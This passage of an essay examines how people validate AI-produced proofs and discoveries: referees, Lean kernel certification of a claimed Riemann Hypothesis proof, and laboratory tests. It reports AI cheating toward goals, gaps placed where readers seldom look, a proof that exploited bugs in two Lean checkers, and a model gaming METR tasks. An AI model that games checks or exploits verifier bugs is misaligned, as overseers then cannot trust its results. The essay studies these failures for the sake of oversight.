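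Anthropic says that Conrey and Goldston examined the paper "on short notice", but it does not say what they asked to change. It published the result on 10 August and by 13 August had replaced the paper with a revised 17-page version. Anthropic says the revision makes the proof clearer and adds more historical context, and it mentions no mathematical correction. The updated announcement also credits Aryan, whose earlier work the original announcement left out.

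The paper makes it easy to compare its result with older ones. Its figure of two thirds matches the share that Montgomery obtained by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis. The method also works for some similar functions that are known to have zeros off the line. That would suggest an error if the result put every zero on the line, but the result covers only a share of them. Eric Easley of Anthropic worked out that methods of this type cannot get much past 68%, so validators have a good reason not to push this one further.

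Claude's agents had been suspicious too. Anthropic published a transcript, *How the one-half result was found*, from an earlier stage when the proof reached only 50%. In it, the agent that found the argument listed ways it might be wrong. The first was "Too strong to be new", a doubt that a referee might well have started with.

### Why reading worked in these two cases

Both arguments were short. The simplified disproof of Erdős's conjecture takes about five pages, and Victor Wang, one of its nine authors, thought Alon and colleagues might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. Hales's referees had to check hundreds of pages and a large body of computation. But shortness can also count against a paper. Goldston says on *The Dan Goldston Website* that referees quickly rejected two papers from the line of work behind Claude's proof, mainly because the papers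 were simple and the proofs short.

The tools were also familiar. Wang thought that a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory was enough background for the simplified disproof, and Arul Shankar called the original a very "human" proof. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, and he guesses that this set is fairly short for the unit distance result. His measure is close to one of legibility, meaning how easily a qualified person can follow and check reasoning. An expert who can rebuild most of an argument from a few hints will probably notice if a step is missing. Gowers also expects AI to solve many problems soon whose solutions will be harder to dismiss as easy in hindsight, and those solutions may be harder to rebuild.

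OpenAI and Anthropic could get some of the best-qualified people in the world to look at a famous problem almost immediately. Wood believes the experts who studied the OpenAI proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one a month earlier. But nobody had a reason to assemble them until the model claimed a proof.

If Wood is right, the validators could almost have produced the argument themselves, because they had the ability and lacked only a reason to look in that place. This is the easy case for the validator model. It is little evidence that people could check a proof that rests on ideas no living expert has, and even less that they could check work in fields where a validator cannot tell which steps matter.

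Both proofs were correct, so these cases show that good readers can recognise a sound argument, but they don't show how often the same readers would reject a subtly broken one. The companies also chose to publish these results. Wood notes that the OpenAI result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and she thinks mathematicians are not sufficiently prepared for AI for which convincing people is easier than being right.

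### When wrong proofs are well written

Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers as well. They would emphasise the wrong things, so a referee could often tell from the prose that the reasoning was poor. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. He thinks AI-generated proofs "will always look convincing", whether or not they are right.

If clumsy writing no longer gives wrong proofs away, referees could approve many more of them, even if they read as carefully as ever. Suppose referees receive 100 claimed proofs, of which 80 are wrong, and clumsy writing lets them dismiss 72 of the wrong ones at a glance. The good validator from the first section, who catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct work, then reads the other 28 and on average approves 18 correct proofs and 1.6 wrong ones, a residual error of about 8%. If the wrong proofs are as well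 written as the right ones, the same validator has to read all 100 and approves 18 correct proofs and 16 wrong ones, a residual error of 47%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much referees may have relied on quick first impressions to filter out wrong proofs.

The success rate matters for the same reason. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by Tao, leaves the rate unspecified in a general conjecture about what AI will be able to do at some cost, with some supervision, and with "some non-trivial success rate". A system that is right one time in five and one that is right 99 times in 100 could both satisfy the conjecture, but a referee would have to treat them very differently.

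The author's record also helps readers less than it used to. A new model has no history in the field, and it can write correct and incorrect proofs in the same confident style. When Furman and Alpöge took responsibility for Claude's paper, they staked their own reputations in place of the author's. Readers can rely on that, but only as far as Furman and Alpöge understood the proof.

AI may also make mistakes where referees don't expect them. Referees learn where proofs go wrong from years of human mistakes, but Tao said of one AI error that no human would have made it. He also warned that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it. If the goal is a proof that a reader accepts, a gap could end up where readers seldom look. An honest author leaves gaps by accident, so there is no reason for them to cluster there.

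Readers can protect themselves by working through an argument instead of only reading it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how Martin Hairer, another Fields Medallist, handles AI-assisted mathematics by attacking the argument, tracing its sources and rewriting it in his own words. Alon and colleagues similarly wrote their own version of the OpenAI proof. Rewriting is a demanding test because it is hard to restate a vague step without noticing that something is missing, even when the step reads smoothly. But it works only if somebody understands the argument well enough to rewrite it, and it takes far more time than a first reading. Tao thinks that forcing AI systems to write their proofs in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

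## Proofs checked by machine that no human has read

Tao suggests writing proofs in a formal language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that most AI systems now do this with Lean, a proof assistant that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying that software works as intended. In November 2026, Lean became the only practical way to check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

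### How Lean checks a proof

One very simple theorem is that, for any two statements P and Q, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

1. Somebody writes the formal statement. Lean treats a statement as a description of what would count as a proof of it. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. A proof of "if A then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
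2. The author, who may be a person or an AI, writes the proof, usually as a series of instructions such as "split into cases" or "simplify".
3. A large program, the elaborator, expands these instructions into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's minimal internal language. Here the term is a procedure that takes a pair (p, q) and returns (q, p).
4. The kernel goes through the term and works out what it proves. Since q proves Q and p proves P, the pair (q, p) proves "Q and P". That matches the formal statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had returned (p, q) by mistake, the kernel would have rejected it.

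The kernel can check a proof term regardless of how it was produced, so only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and it is small enough for experts to study closely. If a mistake by the author or the elaborator makes the proof term invalid, the kernel should reject it.

Every proof rests on some axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, all of which mathematicians use routinely. Under the first, two statements are equal if each implies the other. Under the second, objects that a construction treats as the same are equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. The third lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for picking it. An author can declare more axioms, including the theorem to be proved, so a validator asks Lean to list every axiom the theorem depends on.

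The same list also shows unfinished steps. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue with the rest of the argument, but it gives a warning and records the gap as an extra axiom.

### What a person still has to check

The kernel checks whether a proof matches a formal statement, but somebody has to read the statement to check that it means what people think it means.

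Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, gives a two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the definition, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous. If a library wrongly defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, "every non-trivial zero lies on the critical line" would look the same but have a one-line proof, since there would be no zeros to check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it after the Riemann Hypothesis and prove it. An author can even redefine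 the basic symbols, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, includes famous conjectures whose statements its maintainers have checked. Its statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is one line long. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½, meaning that *s* lies on the critical line.

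The trivial zeros of the zeta function are the negative even numbers, where mathematicians have long known why the function is zero. None of them is on the critical line, so the Riemann hypothesis would be false if it included them. Mathlib writes them as −2(n + 1), where *n* is a natural number, and adds 1 because *n* can be 0.

The statement excludes s = 1 because zeta has no value there and grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives zeta a conventional value at 1. If that value were 0, the statement without the exclusion would count 1 as a zero off the line. The value is about −0.98, so the exclusion changes nothing, but it means readers don't need to know the value to check the statement.

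The meaning of the line also depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that formalized the theory of zeta and the related Dirichlet L-functions. The project used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes whenever its first term and its step have no common factor. A wrong definition would probably have made such proofs fail.

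Other theorems have much longer formal statements. Buzzard reports that one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false and could not have been proved. But a list with a spurious extra entry could still pass, because it would still contain every real group.

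Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where this happens. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

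### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had vouched for Claude's paper on zeta zeros in August, posted a four-page note on his website in which he said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and the version of it for all Dirichlet L-functions. The note came with about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-generated written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge judged unreadable. At 50 pages a day, a person would need about 20 working years just to read it.

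Eight days earlier, Buzzard's post had listed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's note, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in Alpöge's favour and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

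The statement was the easiest part to verify, because Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version, which he had not written and which experts in Lean and number theory had already checked.

Compiling the code took more work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the afternoon of 20 November he had compiled all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same raw proof file.

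To answer the third question, the community wrote a small file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definition of zeta.

For the last question, Sutherland listed the proof's axioms and found only the three standard ones, so the proof had no hidden assumptions or unfinished steps. Lean's kernel replayed every module. He also used a plain export of the proof, about 62 gigabytes of data that does nothing when opened. This mattered because compiling Lean code can run other instructions its author put there. Two independently written checkers accepted the export, nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third,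 lean4lean, accepted the compiled modules.

His log also records some problems. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed when he raised it. The versions of two checkers in the latest Lean release could not process the proof because they did not support one construction in it, so he had to use a newer version of con-leche. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that some full replays were still running on 22 November, the day after the certification.

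Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled and checked the proof and found no errors, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped both produce and check the proof, but the verdicts came from ordinary deterministic programs. Anyone with a fast machine and 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run in a few minutes.

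Validators need very reliable checks when most claims are wrong. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. If 999 in 1,000 claims are wrong, a referee who never rejects a correct proof can accept only about one wrong proof in 100,000 if 99% of accepted proofs are to be correct. No human reader is nearly that reliable, but a proof assistant's kernel plausibly is.

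The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. They don't require a machine check, and acceptance may depend on people being able to follow the proof.

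### Could the checkers all be wrong?

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. It used a gap in the kernel's checks that let an author prove any statement, including false ones.

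de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and that the proof got past both. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that the team pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report, and that nanoda's developers had already repaired theirs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Other proof assistants have had similar faults, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

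The episode weakens the usual argument for using several checkers. If two checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a given flaw, and their faults were unrelated, both would miss it about one time in a million. But an author who knows about both faults can write a proof that exploits them together, so the probabilities can no longer be multiplied. AI matters here because it can find bugs and, as an author of proofs, has a reason to use them. The same month, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a release note from Lean (2026). In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. This is somewhat reassuring, but the incentive to exploit a bug grows with the difficulty of the theorem.

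Breitner decided that Lean needed a checker with its own proof of correctness, which led to con-leche. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true when read as claims about mathematical sets, provided that set theory is free of contradictions. This rules out programming mistakes like the ones in July and also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might have a flaw.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A program that Claude wrote therefore helped certify a theorem that Claude had helped prove. Chris Bailey's nanoda and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean also accepted the Riemann proof, which makes the certification less circular.

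Con-leche could still fail if the software that turns it into a running program had a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both languages' tools have the same fault, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs.

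Size is now the harder problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running outside checkers does not scale that far. This isn't a problem for the Riemann Hypothesis proof, where an error would go undetected only if several separately written checkers, including one that comes with a correctness proof, all had faults that let it through. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong is roughly zero, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

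### Who steered the proof, and who can explain it

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's note on his collaboration with Claude, which ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that already appeared together in a much simpler setting, and he found the right place to try the combination on the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

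The starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar question in a simpler branch of mathematics. To bound the number of solutions to certain equations, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes *m* times at each of *N* solutions, then *N* is at most *d/m*, so a high multiplicity gives a tight bound. Showing that a polynomial vanishes many times requires differentiating it, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

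Alpöge's substitute was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. Each link takes the place of one more multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge presents this as the line that will astonish other mathematicians.

In a footnote, Alpöge concedes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he told readers he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". So a mathematician chose the approach, but for at least a few weeks nobody, including him, could explain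 the whole argument.

People began trying to explain the proof at once. Rubinstein, working with Claude, Codex and Gemini, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide covers only the zeta function and aims to put the argument in the language of classical number theory. It shows that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen, and for some steps it refers to the Lean code. Readers can now see the outline of the argument, but a mathematician could not check the hardest parts by reading this draft.

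On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein's team ran the full set of checks on it, and after five hours all six kernels the team used had accepted it. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would shrink quickly. A mathematician who could follow 500 lines a day would still need more than two years to finish the readable edition.

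Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Unlike Alpöge's manuscript, this one has an author who can presumably explain each step, but nobody yet knows whether it is right.

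### Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes

Two other results from 2026 help to show what was unusual about this one.

In September Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had worked on for 11 days, "largely autonomously", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the result at 13 million lines and 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. According to a technical note by Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude's agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A mistake in one of those could waste effort but could not make the final theorem false, because Lean's kernel checks how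 everything fits together, so people only had to get the one-line statement right.

Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, tried to compile the code on his own machine, in a sandbox in case it did something harmful, but ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic, which owns the model that generated the proof, then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. A validator without access to such a machine could not have done this check.

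Buzzard also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Experts had understood Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, and Claude followed a published account of it from 1995, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT*. The formalization made people more confident in an argument they already had. With the Riemann Hypothesis, however, certification came before any explanation that a person could follow.

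The Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions, asks whether a smooth flow governed by the equations of fluid motion always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a "forced" version, in which a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The Lean proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that it passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves.

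Mathematicians still disagree about whether the result answers the original question, and the outside force is an obvious point of dispute. The Clay Institute's official description permits such a force in a proof of breakdown, so the result may meet its wording, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down by itself. De Moura thinks the remaining distrust has more to do with ethical complaints about AI companies than with the proof. That may be true of many critics, but a proof checker can't determine which question mathematicians meant to ask.

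On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster had held back a result in September because it had not yet been verified in Lean. At least some mathematicians now want a machine check before they publish their own work.

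### Correctness without understanding

The Riemann case is the best evidence so far for the validator model. Within a day, people who could not follow the argument and had no need to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic had established beyond reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. They could have rejected it just as easily. The proof's length, the author's reputation and the persuasiveness of the prose did not affect the result. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof spent years on it and gave up without certifying it.

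The certificate is also useful by itself. Mathematicians have proved many results in number theory, and some in computing, by assuming a generalised form of the hypothesis. The results that assume it only for Dirichlet L-functions are now unconditional, whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis is true.

However, humans made most of their contribution to validation before the proof existed. Experts had written and checked a one-line statement of the problem, in a library with sound definitions, and others had spent years building the checkers. People can therefore use this kind of control only where they have already said exactly what they want, which can be hard even within mathematics, as the classification of finite simple groups shows.

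Several mathematicians would say that the validators have missed the point of proving the theorem. Tao told an interviewer in March that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If so, much of a proof's value lies in its idea, which a kernel check doesn't convey. Alpöge expects his method to extend to an even more general version of the hypothesis, but nobody else is currently well placed to judge whether he is right.

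People may still come to understand the proof, since the argument became far shorter in five days and experts have hardly started on it. Shortening a proof does not guarantee that anyone understands it, though. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his because he still had some small doubts about the proof. According to June slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze called Lean an assistant for navigating the "thick jungle" of the proof. But Commelin's team had to work through the proof themselves to write the formal version, and they learned something on the way. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Claude wrote most of the formal version, and the people who certified it learned only that it was correct.

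## Checking a result by experiment

Lean could certify a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because the hypothesis has already been written in a formal language. Nobody can do that for the claim that a drug works against leukaemia, but a validator can give the drug to leukaemia cells and count the survivors. The count doesn't depend on whether the idea came from a careful argument or a lucky guess.

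### Outcome signals

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the aim of scalable oversight as getting models to produce truths that no human knows or can verify. He sees a precedent in science, where people have for centuries discovered truths that nobody knew beforehand. One way they did this was by using outcome signals, such as which ideas solved a practical problem or correctly predicted the result of an experiment. People can check these outcomes without knowing the answer in advance.

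For example, in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune that night, without having to check the calculation. Le Verrier later used similar reasoning to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit by another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Anyone who believed in Vulcan because Le Verrier had been right about Neptune would have been misled, while observations with telescopes led to the right conclusion both times.

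Hubinger doesn't think outcome signals account for all progress. Many fields advance for long periods without new experiments, and philosophy advances without any. Outcomes also reward people for discovering things but not for sharing them, and he notes that AI companies keep many of their discoveries to themselves.

Passing a test is evidence for a result only if wrong results fail the test more often than right ones. The same condition applied to human readers. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 50 work, and a laboratory test rejects 90% of the useless drugs and 20% of the good ones. Then 40 good drugs and 95 useless ones pass, a residual error of 70%. A second test with the same accuracy leaves 32 good drugs and about 10 useless ones, and a third leaves about 26 and 1. So even a mediocre test can be enough if the validator can follow it with others. This assumes that the tests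 make unrelated mistakes. Repeating one test on the same cells would probably pass the same useless drugs again.

### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests of ideas from Co-Scientist, a Google system built on the Gemini language model. A scientist gives the system a research goal. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament then ranks the hypotheses, and another agent refines the best.

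"Towards an AI co-scientist" acknowledges that the system's own ranking is not evidence of truth. Expert opinion added little. For 11 research goals, the specialists who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from best (1) to worst (4). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good.

The laboratory tests were more informative. The team had the system search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments, and gave cancer specialists its top 30 candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The specialists chose five to test on cells in dishes. Three reduced the cells' survival and two had little or no effect.

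The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for the non-leukaemic control cells. The team thinks this 18-fold gap might make treatment possible. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to halve their growth would have harmed the control cells more. The team reports that the other two drugs failed in the line where KIRA6 did worst, so it may have rejected a drug that works on other cells.

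Four of the eight drugs worked. This result reflects the system and the specialists together. Nobody knows how well the specialists would have done without the system, or how many of the 25 ideas they passed over would have worked.

Any laboratory with the right cells can test whether KIRA6 slows their growth, but judging whether the idea was new took people who knew the literature. In its own review, the system rated the idea as moderately new and noted that others had already targeted the same protein in this leukaemia with other compounds.

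No one involved could judge whether the drugs would help patients. Binimetinib, one of the first three successes, stopped most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low doses, but an earlier clinical trial had found that the drug alone did little for heavily treated patients with one genetic type of the disease. Co-Scientist suggested using it as a first treatment instead. In a later analysis that was presented as a success, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had a lot of treatment, which sounds much like the group in the disappointing trial. Gottweis and colleagues stress that cell tests can't replace animal studies and clinical trials.

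Experts chose three proteins that the system had proposed as targets for treating liver scarring. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning it.

The remaining case compared the system's answer with one people already had. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria, sometimes carrying antibiotic resistance. The pieces build their own protein shell and combine it with tails from different viruses, which lets them enter more species. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and minimal background. Its top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, matched their finding.

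Here only the Imperial group could judge whether the answer was new or true, because only they had the experiments. This is a clean test, since the group knew the answer and the system presumably did not. But the group also knew that the question had an interesting answer, and the way they posed it may have helped the system. A single success is also little evidence of how often the system is wrong. The match would mean much less if the system had somehow seen the unpublished result, a suspicion that became central to a discovery announced the following year.

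### The enzyme system that two groups found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists gave "only high-level direction", according to its report *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026). According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20.

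One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes and a second gene of unknown function. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery was the combination, which Anthropic named ART. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to a series of distinct short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results very interesting but says they don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

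Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor covers them. His group nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. A year earlier it had also analysed the public viral RNA data that Claude's agents later retrieved to support their hypothesis.

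The group had published none of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he had also given Claude access to project files and Slack messages. He says he can't be sure his data influenced the result, but he disputes that the discovery was autonomous, arguing that the question was narrow and that experts had already prepared the data. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Both accounts could be true, since the repeats were in public databases.

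Claude's agent had searched the literature, but a literature search can't find unpublished work. Only a few specialists who knew one another's projects could judge whether the result was new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told reporters that many in the field knew about these systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for checking novelty, though its coders agreed less often on this item than on others.

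It was easier to judge whether the result was true. Anyone can look up the repeats and count them, and another laboratory can rerun the RNA experiment. The Copenhagen group saw the same pattern, which also supports the finding. That agreement is weaker evidence if Claude's agents got the idea from Copenhagen, but the repeats are there either way. When a validator only needs to know whether a result is true, an experiment makes it much less important where the idea came from.

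### Passing the test without doing the task

An experiment lets a validator check an answer without examining how the generator reached it, but this is a weakness if the generator can pass the test with a wrong answer.

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust. The automatic scores alone could not have revealed the difference, so somebody had to examine how the model had passed, even though testing was supposed to make that unnecessary.

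A wrong result is less likely to pass a test on cells in a dish than a check by a scoring program, but the instruments and the people reading them can still be wrong. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues point out that critics later questioned how the lab had identified what it made. If the identification is wrong, an experiment can be counted as a success even though it didn't produce the compound.

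A generator can also run many experiments and report only the one that worked. If each of 20 worthless ideas has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Hubinger blames this kind of selection for the replication crisis, in which researchers could not reproduce many published results. The usual defence is to test the successful idea again on new data. A validator can insist on that without understanding the idea, but has to know how many attempts there were.

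### Slow results, and failures nobody can risk

Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI can propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories and clinical trials can test them. More laboratories could run more tests, but they wouldn't shorten the long ones. If each trial has to follow patients for two years, a research programme that waits for each result before setting the next task completes five tasks in a decade. Its managers will be tempted to set the next task early, and then people build on untested results. Some research can't be tested at all, and even where tests exist, someone has to review the results.

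Hubinger suggests that markets partly solve the problem of delay. Investors fund an idea because they expect it to work, so its author gets a reward before the outcome is known, and investors who often guess wrong lose money. He would like to train AI systems similarly, by rewarding them for ideas that change good forecasts. The reward then comes sooner, but until the outcome is known, a validator relies on the forecasters' judgement, and the forecasters need a record of outcomes from similar cases.

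Some tests would cause the harm they are meant to rule out. Nobody can safely release a modified virus to see whether it spreads between people, or give an AI system everything it would need to sabotage a company just to see whether it would. Testers have to use a substitute, such as animals, a simulation or an isolated network, and then argue that the substitute resembles the real thing.

### What a run without failures supports

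Even when testing is safe, rare failures take an enormous number of tests to rule out. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

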